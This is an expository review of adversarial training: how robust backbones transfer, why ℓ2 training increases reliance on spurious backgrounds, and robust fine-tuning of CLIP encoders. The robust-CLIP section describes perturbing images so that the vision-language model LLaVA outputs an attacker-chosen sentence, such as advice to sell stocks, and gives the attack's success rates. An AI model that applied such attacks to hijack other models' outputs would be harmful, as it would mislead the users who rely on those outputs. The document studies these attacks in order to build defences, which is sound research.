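Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, asked why robust networks are less accurate even though they seem to keep far more information about the input than they need. Images can be reconstructed from these networks' features, but according to information bottleneck theory, a good classifier keeps only the information it needs to predict the label.

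Their answer distinguishes the information in a representation from the information that the classifier uses. A representation that can be inverted exactly contains everything about the input, however faintly. *Effective information* is the part that remains when we perturb the weights with noise chosen to resemble the randomness of training. It depends on how strongly the representation responds to changes in the input, which the Fisher information matrix measures. An attacker who changes the input by a small amount ε can change the representation by at most about ε²λ/2, where λ is the response in the most sensitive direction. Adversarial training reduces λ, so faint details remain in the representation but get lost in the noise.

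It isn't obvious that this should improve transfer. Terzi and colleagues offer two reasons it might. The features still contain details that were irrelevant to the source labels, and a new linear classifier might use them. The weights also hold less information about the source dataset, so the features should be less specific to it. But any details too faint for the old classifier may also be too faint for the new one, and the researchers accept that the features may be badly organized for a given new task. They therefore predicted a trade-off in which ordinary backbones do better on tasks close to the source and robust ones on distant tasks.

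They tested this with ResNet-50s, using ε = 1 for the CIFAR backbones and ε = 3 for ImageNet. They retrained the final classifier and the batch normalization layer before it, which rescales and shifts each feature.

| Source | Target | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 35.8% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 55.6% | 70.6% |
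| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 50.5% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet | Cars | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 72.8% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet | Birds | 53.6% | 35.9% |
| ImageNet | Dogs | 88.4% | 66.3% |

The dog photographs come from ImageNet, and the robust backbone loses 22 points on them. Across the datasets, its advantage grew with a measure of the distance between source and target images. With ImageNet as the source, distance is hard to separate from resolution, because the robust backbone wins on tiny images and loses on these sets of sharp photographs. The CIFAR backbones avoid this problem because all the images are about the same size. The robust backbone gains nine points going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 but loses almost six in the other direction. This reversal would make sense if an ordinary network trained on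 100 categories learns most of what it needs to classify ten, but one trained on ten misses much of what it needs for 100.

Terzi and colleagues also found that the robust CIFAR-100 backbone's lead on SVHN shrank from 15 points to 0.2 when they retrained the batch normalization layers throughout the network and left the convolutional weights unchanged. Both backbones then scored about 91%. This suggests that the ordinary backbone already computed most of what SVHN requires, but at the wrong scale for the new images. If so, a good part of the robust advantage with frozen features comes from activations that adapt better to unfamiliar images, and a practitioner can get much of that advantage by retraining a small fraction of the weights.

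They concluded that a general-purpose backbone should be trained adversarially unless one knows the task in advance, but their results don't support such a broad rule. If most of the unknown tasks involve sharp photographs of everyday things, a normally trained backbone is the better choice.

### Where the predictions differ

The effect of distance doesn't show whether Terzi and colleagues or Xu and colleagues are right, because both theories predict it. In the bound on target loss, regularization can only help by reducing the distance between the tasks. If they are already close, there is little to reduce, and any increase in source loss still adds fully to the bound. Deng and colleagues' model, by contrast, predicts a gain only if the target relies on the same underlying directions as the source tasks, so a target that shares none of them shouldn't benefit. The 26-point gain in transfer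 from ImageNet to house numbers fits this model less well, although photographs and digits do share edges and curves.

Varying the amount of source data is a better test of the three theories. In Deng and colleagues' model, adversarial training helps because the learner estimates the shared directions from limited data. With unlimited source examples, ordinary training finds them too and the advantage disappears. Under the other two theories, the advantage need not disappear. Robust ResNet-50s pretrained on all of ImageNet still gained 15 points on CIFAR-10 with frozen features, so limited data is probably not the whole explanation. However, 1.28 million images may be too few for the advantage to disappear even if it is.

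The theories also disagree about what could replace adversarial training. If Xu and colleagues are right, other regularizers should work as well, whether or not they make the network robust. Terzi and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since blurring the training images doesn't encourage a network to keep details that its labels don't require. But their argument about information in the weights is also about regularization. For Deng and colleagues, the right substitute depends on the data, and a penalty that suits sparse signals may not suit tasks of varying strength.

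The absolute accuracies support Xu and colleagues' view, since some simple regularizers did beat adversarial training. But both of their target datasets consist of 32-pixel images, so the result may not hold for sharp photographs. A more decisive experiment would compare robust backbones with backbones regularized in other ways, all with equal source accuracy, on targets that vary in resolution and distance from the source data. Until then, blurring and weight decay are worth trying first for small images because, unlike adversarial training, they add almost no computation to pretraining.

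## How adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Most of the transfer experiments so far trained and tested each classifier on images collected in the same way. If nearly every gull in a dataset stands near water, a classifier can score well by recognizing the water, and the problem only appears when it is tested on a gull in a car park. The parts of an image that determine the label are its *core features*, and the parts that only happen to correlate with the label in the training data are *spurious features*. A *natural distribution shift* is a change in the images that comes from something like a new setting, camera or viewpoint rather than from editing pixels.

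Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argued in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds. Several researchers had blamed adversarial vulnerability on spurious correlations, so one might expect adversarial training to help with shifts that break those correlations.

### Why a second feature blunts an attack

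Suppose two features always have the same value in clean data, and a model predicts a number from their weighted sum. On clean data, it makes the same predictions with a weight of 1 on one feature as with a weight of 0.5 on each. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the first model's prediction by ε and the second's by only about 0.71ε, because the attacker has to split the budget between two features. Using both features therefore makes the model more robust, even though the second adds no information.

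A spurious feature matches the core feature only imperfectly, so using it also has a cost. To weigh the two effects, Moayeri and colleagues analyzed a linear regression problem in which the correct output is

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

Here X is the list of features, θ* is the list of true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the weighted sum, and W is random noise with variance σ_w². The features follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The true weights of the spurious features are zero, so a model trained in the ordinary way on enough data would not rely on them.

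For each example, the attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. The squared error under attack is therefore (|error| + ε‖θ‖_q)², where θ is the model's list of weights and ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest that the attacker can move the prediction. Averaged over all examples, the loss is

L(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

The term σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w² is the mean squared error without an attack. The constants c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36 come from the average absolute size of a normally distributed error. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 attack, the square root of the sum of squared weights for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack.

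In this example, one core and one spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise variance is 0.01, and the budget is ε = 0.5. The formula gives these losses for three choices of weights.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Error without attack | Loss, ℓ1 attack | Loss, ℓ2 attack | Loss, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
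| (0.9, 0) | 0.020 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.014 | 0.301 | 0.304 | 0.358 |

Reducing the core weight to 0.9 reduces how far an attacker can shift the prediction, but it also makes the predictions systematically too small. Putting a weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature corrects much of this bias and lowers the clean error from 0.020 to 0.014. Under an ℓ2 attack, the added weight increases the largest shift an attacker can cause only from 0.450 to 0.453. The best weights for the ℓ2 attack are about (0.80, 0.15), so adversarial training would use the spurious feature even though it does not determine the correct output.

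The clean error of the model with weights (0.9, 0.1) rises from 0.014 to 0.030 if the two features become independent, and to 0.046 if their correlation reverses to −0.8. The model with weights (0.9, 0) stays at 0.020 throughout. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with two core and three spurious features. Adversarially trained models that could use all five features were consistently more vulnerable to a change in the correlations than models restricted to the core features. When the correlations held, either kind of model could have the lower clean error.

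### Why the ℓ∞ norm is different

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε at once, so splitting the weight between the core and spurious features gives no protection. In the example, the spurious weight of 0.1 raises the attacker's reach from 0.45 back to 0.50, and the loss is higher than with the true weights.

Two standard ways of penalizing large weights differ in the same way. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, showed that ℓ2 adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and tends to share weight among correlated features. ℓ∞ training behaves like the lasso, which penalizes absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the lasso and ℓ∞ training produced almost indistinguishable weights.

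The ℓ∞ result reverses if the spurious feature has a large enough *scale*, meaning that its values vary widely compared with the attacker's budget. If we multiply the spurious feature by three, the model needs a weight of only 0.033 to get the same effect as before, and the attacker gains less from it. The loss under ℓ∞ attack is then 0.320, slightly below the 0.322 of the best model that uses only the core feature. In this example, the spurious feature becomes worth using once its scale is more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that of the core feature. With a weaker correlation, it would need a larger scale.

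A background may well have a large scale in this sense. Turning a forest into a sea takes large changes to thousands of pixels, while two similar birds may differ only by a faint stripe.

The regression model has two important limits. It puts core and spurious features in separate entries of X, whereas in a photograph the same pixels can carry both, as when an object's colour is spurious but its shape is not. Also, ordinary training produces no reliance on spurious features in the regression model, so adversarial training can only increase that reliance or leave it at zero, whereas real networks already use backgrounds after ordinary training.

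Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a case where adversarial training can instead reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In their classification problem the core feature is noisy, so an ordinary classifier uses the spurious one as well. They trained a classifier, used it to perturb the training data, and trained a second classifier on the result. When the spurious correlation in the training data was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations often made the second classifier more accurate than the first on test data without that correlation. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one. ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent benefit. Standard adversarial training showed the same pattern as this two-stage version, but the experiments used linear classifiers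 on artificial data with two features.

Adversarial training can increase or decrease reliance on backgrounds, depending on the norm and on how easy the object is to recognize. It is most likely to increase reliance when training uses the ℓ2 norm and the background is conspicuous.

### Twenty robust networks and their backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 of the adversarially trained networks released by Salman and colleagues, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each architecture, five networks were trained with ℓ2 perturbation budgets from 0.25 to 5, and five with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Normally trained versions of both architectures served as baselines.

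ImageNet-9 is a benchmark that sorts some ImageNet categories into nine groups and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another image in the same group, so a dog might appear on a lawn from a different dog photograph. In another version, the background comes from an image in a random group. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the *background gap*. Objects are pasted in both versions, so the gap isolates the effect of breaking the link between background and label.

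Replacing same-group backgrounds with random ones lowered accuracy by 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the ℓ2 network with ε = 5. The drop was larger than the ordinary network's for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks.

The Waterbirds dataset also tests reliance on backgrounds, but in a transfer setting. Its images show birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. With fixed-feature transfer, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when the background didn't match, and the drop generally grew with ε.

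Robust backbones could lead the new classifier to use the water either because they represent backgrounds better or because they represent birds worse. The second explanation is plausible, given how poorly Salman and colleagues' most robust ResNet-50 identified bird species with frozen features. Either way, a classifier trained on such a backbone will depend more on the background.

Another test added noise to either the object or the background and compared the effects on accuracy. On RIVAL10, a set of images in ten broad categories, robust networks became less sensitive to noise on the object, relative to noise on the background, under both norms. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet categories, only the ℓ2 networks did. Moayeri and colleagues suggested that the scale of the backgrounds explains the difference. With ten very different categories, it takes a large change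 to make one category's typical background look like another's, but with 1,000 categories a small change may be enough. They didn't measure this scale directly, so the explanation is a conjecture.

Wider ResNet-50s gave similar results overall. With ℓ2 training at ε = 5, the background gap was 50% larger than in the ordinary network. Some of the ℓ∞ networks had a smaller gap than the ordinary one, which the regression theory doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues' analysis offers a possible reason, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured on real photographs.

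### Lower accuracy as a rival explanation

Robust networks are also less accurate on ImageNet. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work showing that less accurate ImageNet models generally rely more on backgrounds. Some of the increase in the background gap might therefore come from the loss of accuracy.

This problem is most serious for ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that workers photographed in their own homes. Its backgrounds, viewpoints and object rotations differ from ImageNet's. Moayeri and colleagues compared it with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet photographs but leaves each object in its usual surroundings. They divided each network's accuracy on each test set by its ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-C, robust and ordinary networks had about the same ratio, but on ObjectNet the robust networks had a lower one. They concluded that adversarial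 training hurts only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

The ratio doesn't properly correct for accuracy, though. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models. They found that the ObjectNet accuracy of ordinary models closely follows a straight line (r² = 0.95) when plotted against ImageNet accuracy on a *logit* scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The ratio isn't constant along such a line. Suppose the odds of a correct answer on ObjectNet are always a quarter of the odds on ImageNet. A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet would then get 44% on ObjectNet, and one with 56% would get 24%. The ratio falls from 0.58 to 0.43, although both models lie on the same line and neither is unusually dependent on backgrounds.

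Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. Across their models, resistance to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.26 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. This negative correlation agrees with the claim about backgrounds, but it is weak. ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than backgrounds and viewpoints. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) notes that ObjectNet images contain multiple objects, while ImageNet scenes often have just one.

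Comparing the two norms gives better evidence. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks have similar ImageNet accuracy at each of the five budget levels (for example, 62.8% for the ResNet-50 at ℓ2 ε = 3 and 63.9% at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255), but reliance on backgrounds increased more, and more consistently, for ℓ2, as the theory predicts. If lower accuracy alone caused the increase, it should be about equal for both norms, so part of the effect likely comes from the attack itself. A further check would be to compare the ordinary ResNet-18 with the ResNet-50 trained at ℓ2 ε = 1, since their ImageNet accuracies are similar (69.8% and 70.4%).

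Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) changed backgrounds more realistically in *ObjectCompose* by using an image generator to redraw everything around the object. Robust ResNets lost a lot of accuracy when the new backgrounds had unusual colours or textures. When the researchers instead optimized the backgrounds to fool a classifier, networks trained with a larger ε did better. Neither result compares robust and ordinary networks fairly. The researchers selected photographs that a group of ordinary networks classified correctly, which favours ordinary networks on the realistic backgrounds. They also optimized the deceptive backgrounds against an ordinary ResNet-50, which favours robust networks. The study still shows that strong protection against pixel attacks leaves a network vulnerable to a change of scene.

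### Shifts where robust training helps

Taori and colleagues also used video to test models on natural variation other than changes in background. For each frame, they scored each model on the frame it did worst on among up to 20 that looked nearly the same. This resembles an adversarial attack, except that the small changes occur naturally. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than the trend predicted from their accuracy on the original frames.

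Even so, robust ResNet-50s were usually less accurate than the ordinary one on the worst frames, by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second. Adversarial training made their predictions more consistent, but their accuracy was lower to begin with. Practitioners care about the final accuracy, so the ordinary network would still be the better choice in most of these cases.

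A clearer gain appeared on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One network that combined adversarial training with a method for removing noise from its features was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted and 5.7 points more accurate than the corresponding model without these changes. A painting often keeps an object's outline while changing its fine texture, so a network that relies less on texture should have an advantage. The result comes from one network with two modifications, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed.

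In most of the other tests, only training on larger and more varied datasets helped, and even this didn't always work. Robustness to small pixel changes is therefore a poor general guide to performance in a new setting.

### A robust feature can be the wrong feature

Moayeri and colleagues also showed directly that a spurious feature can protect a network from adversarial attacks. They gave CIFAR-10 images a red or green tint that usually indicated which half of the classes the image belonged to, then trained ResNet-18s on them without adversarial training. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8/255, so a standard attack couldn't reverse it. The more reliably the tint indicated the class group, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. The gain in accuracy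 under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

They found a similar effect with real backgrounds when they fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 images. In nearly all cases, a reliable link between background and label raised accuracy under attack more than it raised clean accuracy. These networks' robust accuracy therefore depended partly on backgrounds, and a test set with the usual backgrounds wouldn't reveal this.

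This undermines the idea that robust features are the ones people would use. People can see the sea behind a bird, and small pixel changes don't turn it into a forest, so a classifier can still rely on it after adversarial training. But a person wouldn't call a pigeon a gull because it was photographed on a beach. Adversarial training suppresses some patterns that people can't see, but among the patterns they can see, it doesn't favor relevant ones over irrelevant ones.

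Visualizations don't reveal this problem, because a picture of waves is easy to recognize even if it comes from a feature that a bird classifier should ignore. To tell whether the classifier depends on that feature, researchers have to change the background while keeping the bird the same.

### Reducing the reliance

Ordinary backbones should also be tested for *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and background a model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a CLIP model classified 75.3% of Waterbirds images correctly without any training on the dataset, but only 47.2% in its worst group. Two existing corrections that need no labels from the new task raised worst-group accuracy to 59.2% and 64.9%, and the paper's background-invariant representations raised it further. Fine-tuning can also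 make the problem worse. In *StarFT* (2025), a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet with a method meant to preserve robustness to distribution shift did worse than the original on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

Changing the training images addresses the cause more directly than limiting pixel changes. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) altered each image just enough to make a classifier choose a different class, while keeping the result plausible as a member of that class. They then trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done with adversarial perturbations. The table shows the new network's accuracy on unaltered Waterbirds test images.

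| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial perturbations, new labels | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial perturbations, new labels | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| Plausible changes, new labels | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Average accuracy is nearly the same across the rows, but worst-group accuracy varies by almost 20 points. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so the two middle rows don't measure its effect. They suggest, though, that adversarial perturbations can carry information about backgrounds as well as birds. The method didn't beat ordinary training on the other dataset tested, which pairs large and small dogs with outdoor and indoor scenes.

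Removing reliance on the background can also lower accuracy when the background is informative. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used examples with misleading cues to fine-tune two models that answer questions about images. As the share of these examples grew, the models got better at new misleading cases and worse at ordinary ones. If a camera will always point at the same harbour, the water may be a useful clue, and a classifier that ignores it loses accuracy without any benefit.

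With a frozen backbone, the easiest remedy is to choose the new classifier's training images more carefully. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks often learn the core features even when their final layer relies more on spurious ones, so retraining that layer on images without the spurious correlation greatly reduces the reliance. This can work with a robust backbone only if its features still distinguish the objects themselves. A strongly robust backbone's features may not do so when the differences are subtle, such as those between bird species.

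## Robust image-text encoders and ways to limit the loss

Retraining the last layer on well-chosen images requires labelled examples of the new task. CLIP, the image-text model OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images without such examples. People often use it without further training, so whatever robust training removes from the backbone stays missing.

### How captions become a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which map images and captions to vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images. Training turns each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The loss compares vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

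In *zero-shot* classification, one writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a pigeon", and computes its vector ψ(t). The prediction for an image x is the category whose caption gives the highest cos(φ(x), ψ(t)). The caption vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, but they come from the text encoder instead of being learned from labelled images.

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, use only the image encoder. The open model LLaVA passes the output of CLIP's image encoder through a small connecting network to a language model. Its developers kept CLIP frozen, as did most developers of such models, so an attack on CLIP also affects LLaVA's answers.

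Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, found that CLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell to 0% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2/255. They also altered images to make LLaVA output a sentence of their choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At the same budget, this attack worked on every image they tried when run for 10,000 steps but only 59% of the time when run for 500, so the shorter test alone would have made LLaVA look partly robust.

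### Supervised fine-tuning: TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed the first widely used remedy, TeCoA. It applies adversarial training to the zero-shot classifier. One computes the caption vectors for the training categories (usually ImageNet's 1,000) and freezes them. For each training image, PGD then looks for the perturbation that most increases the loss

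−log( e^{s_y} / Σ_k e^{s_k} ), with s_k = cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_k))

where y is the correct category. The update changes only the image encoder. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robust accuracy of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in the loss. It involves only the captions of the training categories, so fine-tuning can change the image vectors to fit those captions while worsening their match with others, such as a caption for a satellite photograph of a river. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. If fine-tuning tripled the length of one image's vector and shrank another's to a tenth, the loss wouldn't change, but LLaVA's connecting network would receive inputs unlike those it was trained on.

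### Unsupervised fine-tuning: FARE

Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one to minimize

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The attacker chooses an allowed perturbation δ that moves the new encoder's vector as far as possible from the clean image's original vector, and training reduces that distance. Because δ = 0 is allowed, the same loss limits how far the clean image's own vector can drift.

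Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this limits how much the cosine similarity can change for any caption. The change is at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ divided by the length of the longer of the two image vectors. If that length is 10 and the vector has moved by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. However, the guarantee covers only images on which the loss is small, and training on ImageNet photographs doesn't ensure a small loss on satellite images.

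The loss also can't always reach zero. Suppose two images differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, and the original CLIP gives them vectors that are D apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so its new vector must be at least D/2 from one of the original vectors, and the encoder can't fully preserve the original distinction. Photographs of different classes are rarely this close in the datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, so this conflict probably explains only part of the loss in practice.

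Both methods require little computation. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The resulting encoder is the same size, so running it takes no extra computation.

### Where clean accuracy falls

The table compares versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets that the researchers didn't use for fine-tuning.

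| Encoder (training ε) | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: ε = 2/255 | ImageNet: ε = 4/255 | Other datasets: clean | Other datasets: ε = 2/255 | Other datasets: ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
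| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA raises clean accuracy on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, so testing only on that dataset would miss the accuracy lost to robustness elsewhere. On the other datasets, TeCoA loses 13 points at the smaller budget and 19 at the larger, about seven more than FARE in each case. With a budget of 1/255 and a smaller encoder, FARE lost only 3.6 points.

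The robust accuracies are fairly trustworthy. Schlarmann and colleagues used the two gradient-based attacks that AutoAttack runs first, with full access to each encoder, on 1,000 images per dataset. Neither defense adds randomness or extra processing that could interfere with such attacks.

The average loss hides large differences between tasks. These are clean accuracies for the encoders trained at 4/255.

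| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 50.3% | 56.5% |
| Aircraft | 31.8% | 11.8% | 22.0% |
| Pets | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% |

Robust CLIP loses the least accuracy on broad object categories like those in ImageNet, and the most on satellite images and fine-grained categories. It also does worse than ordinary CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas robust ImageNet classifiers did better than standard ones on both. One likely reason is that ordinary CLIP already handles tiny images well, so robust training has little to improve. Another is that the caption vectors stay fixed, whereas in the earlier experiments a new classifier could adapt to the changed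 features.

LLaVA's largest relative drop in accuracy was on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Accuracy fell from 37.1% with CLIP to 27.6% with FARE and 20.7% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. On VQAv2, which asks general questions about images, it fell from 74.5% to 68.3% and 63.2%. LLaVA also made more mistakes about whether an object was present. But the attack that always controlled LLaVA's output with CLIP never succeeded with FARE or TeCoA at budgets up to 4/255.

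### How much of the loss is forgetting

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can erase a model's abilities even without adversarial images. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that full fine-tuning lost substantially more zero-shot accuracy than LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, at similar accuracy on the new task. Measuring the loss caused by robustness itself therefore requires comparing adversarial fine-tuning with clean fine-tuning on the same images.

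Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned a small CLIP encoder on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. One penalizes differences between the category probabilities that the fine-tuned encoder and the frozen original give for the same attacked image. The other penalizes differences between the fine-tuned encoder's outputs for attacked and clean images. The table shows clean accuracy, with a budget of 1/255 for adversarial training.

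| Dataset | CLIP | Clean fine-tuning | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 55.3% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 48.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 55.3% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Pets | 85.9% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 84.8% |
| Food | 75.0% | 70.1% | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 66.8% | 84.0% |
| EuroSAT | 50.8% | 38.6% | 18.9% | 35.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 60.0% | 54.8% | 47.0% | 55.7% |

TeCoA loses 13 points on average, and clean fine-tuning alone accounts for 5.2 of them. Clean fine-tuning accounts for the whole loss on cars and scenes, so those losses can't be attributed to robustness. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the 23-point drop appears only with adversarial training.

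Robustness doesn't account for all of the remaining 7.8 points either. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights further from the original CLIP than clean fine-tuning does, so it may also cause more forgetting. PMG-AFT provides better evidence. It recovers 8.7 of the 13 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, while raising robust accuracy under PGD from 27.0% to 32.0%, so TeCoA's robustness can't have required its full loss of clean accuracy. With only the term that ties the encoder to the original CLIP, clean accuracy reached 58.3%, within two points of CLIP, and robust accuracy was still slightly above TeCoA's.

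These encoders aren't very robust, though. Even the undefended CLIP kept 17.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD, which suggests the attack was weak. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 1.7% for CLIP, 10.3% for TeCoA and 17.9% for PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT's use of the original encoder for guidance also slows training. One pass through the training data took 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA and 234 for clean fine-tuning.

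The choice of fine-tuning data matters too. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) used all of ImageNet and reported average clean accuracy on 15 other datasets of 62.5% for CLIP, 58.3% for FARE, 55.0% for PMG-AFT and 53.6% for TeCoA. TeCoA lost nine points here instead of 13, and PMG-AFT's lead over it shrank to 1.4 points. This is consistent with broader training images causing less forgetting, although the two studies also differ in other ways. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) goes further by fine-tuning adversarially on web images with CLIP's own contrastive loss, plus terms that keep the outputs and features near the originals.

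### Adversarial training from the start

Another way to avoid forgetting is to train adversarially from the beginning, on data as varied as CLIP's. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained ΔCLIP this way on DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about a billion images. They first trained the text encoder on clean data and froze it, then trained the image encoder to match each caption with an attacked version of its image.

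To save computation, ΔCLIP's training began with images 112 pixels wide and two attack steps, and ended with images 336 pixels wide and four steps. The encoder processed about 5.8 billion images, more than 2,000 times as many as in FARE's two passes through ImageNet. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP and with FARE trained at 4/255.

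| Dataset | CLIP: clean | FARE: clean | ΔCLIP: clean | FARE: ε = 4/255 | ΔCLIP: ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 43.9% | 63.3% | 9.7% | 42.9% |
| Cars | 79.4% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| Aircraft | 33.3% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 76.3% | 95.1% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| Pets | 93.6% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 50.8% | 78.6% |
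| EuroSAT | 61.4% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Across the nine datasets that aren't variants of ImageNet, clean accuracy averages 73.0% for ΔCLIP, 72.7% for CLIP and 56.6% for FARE. Large-scale training therefore closes almost all of the gap with the 2021 CLIP. ΔCLIP's average robust accuracy is 56.3%, more than double FARE's 23.8%. The attacks were the same kind of direct gradient attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used.

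The comparison doesn't show how much the attacks during training lowered clean accuracy, because ΔCLIP is a larger network than the CLIP in the table and learned from more images, half of them with machine-written captions. An ordinary CLIP trained on a different public dataset scores 89.6% on cars, so most of ΔCLIP's 12-point gain there probably comes from the data. Measuring this loss would require training an ordinary network of the same size on the same images. That network could well beat ΔCLIP on most of these datasets.

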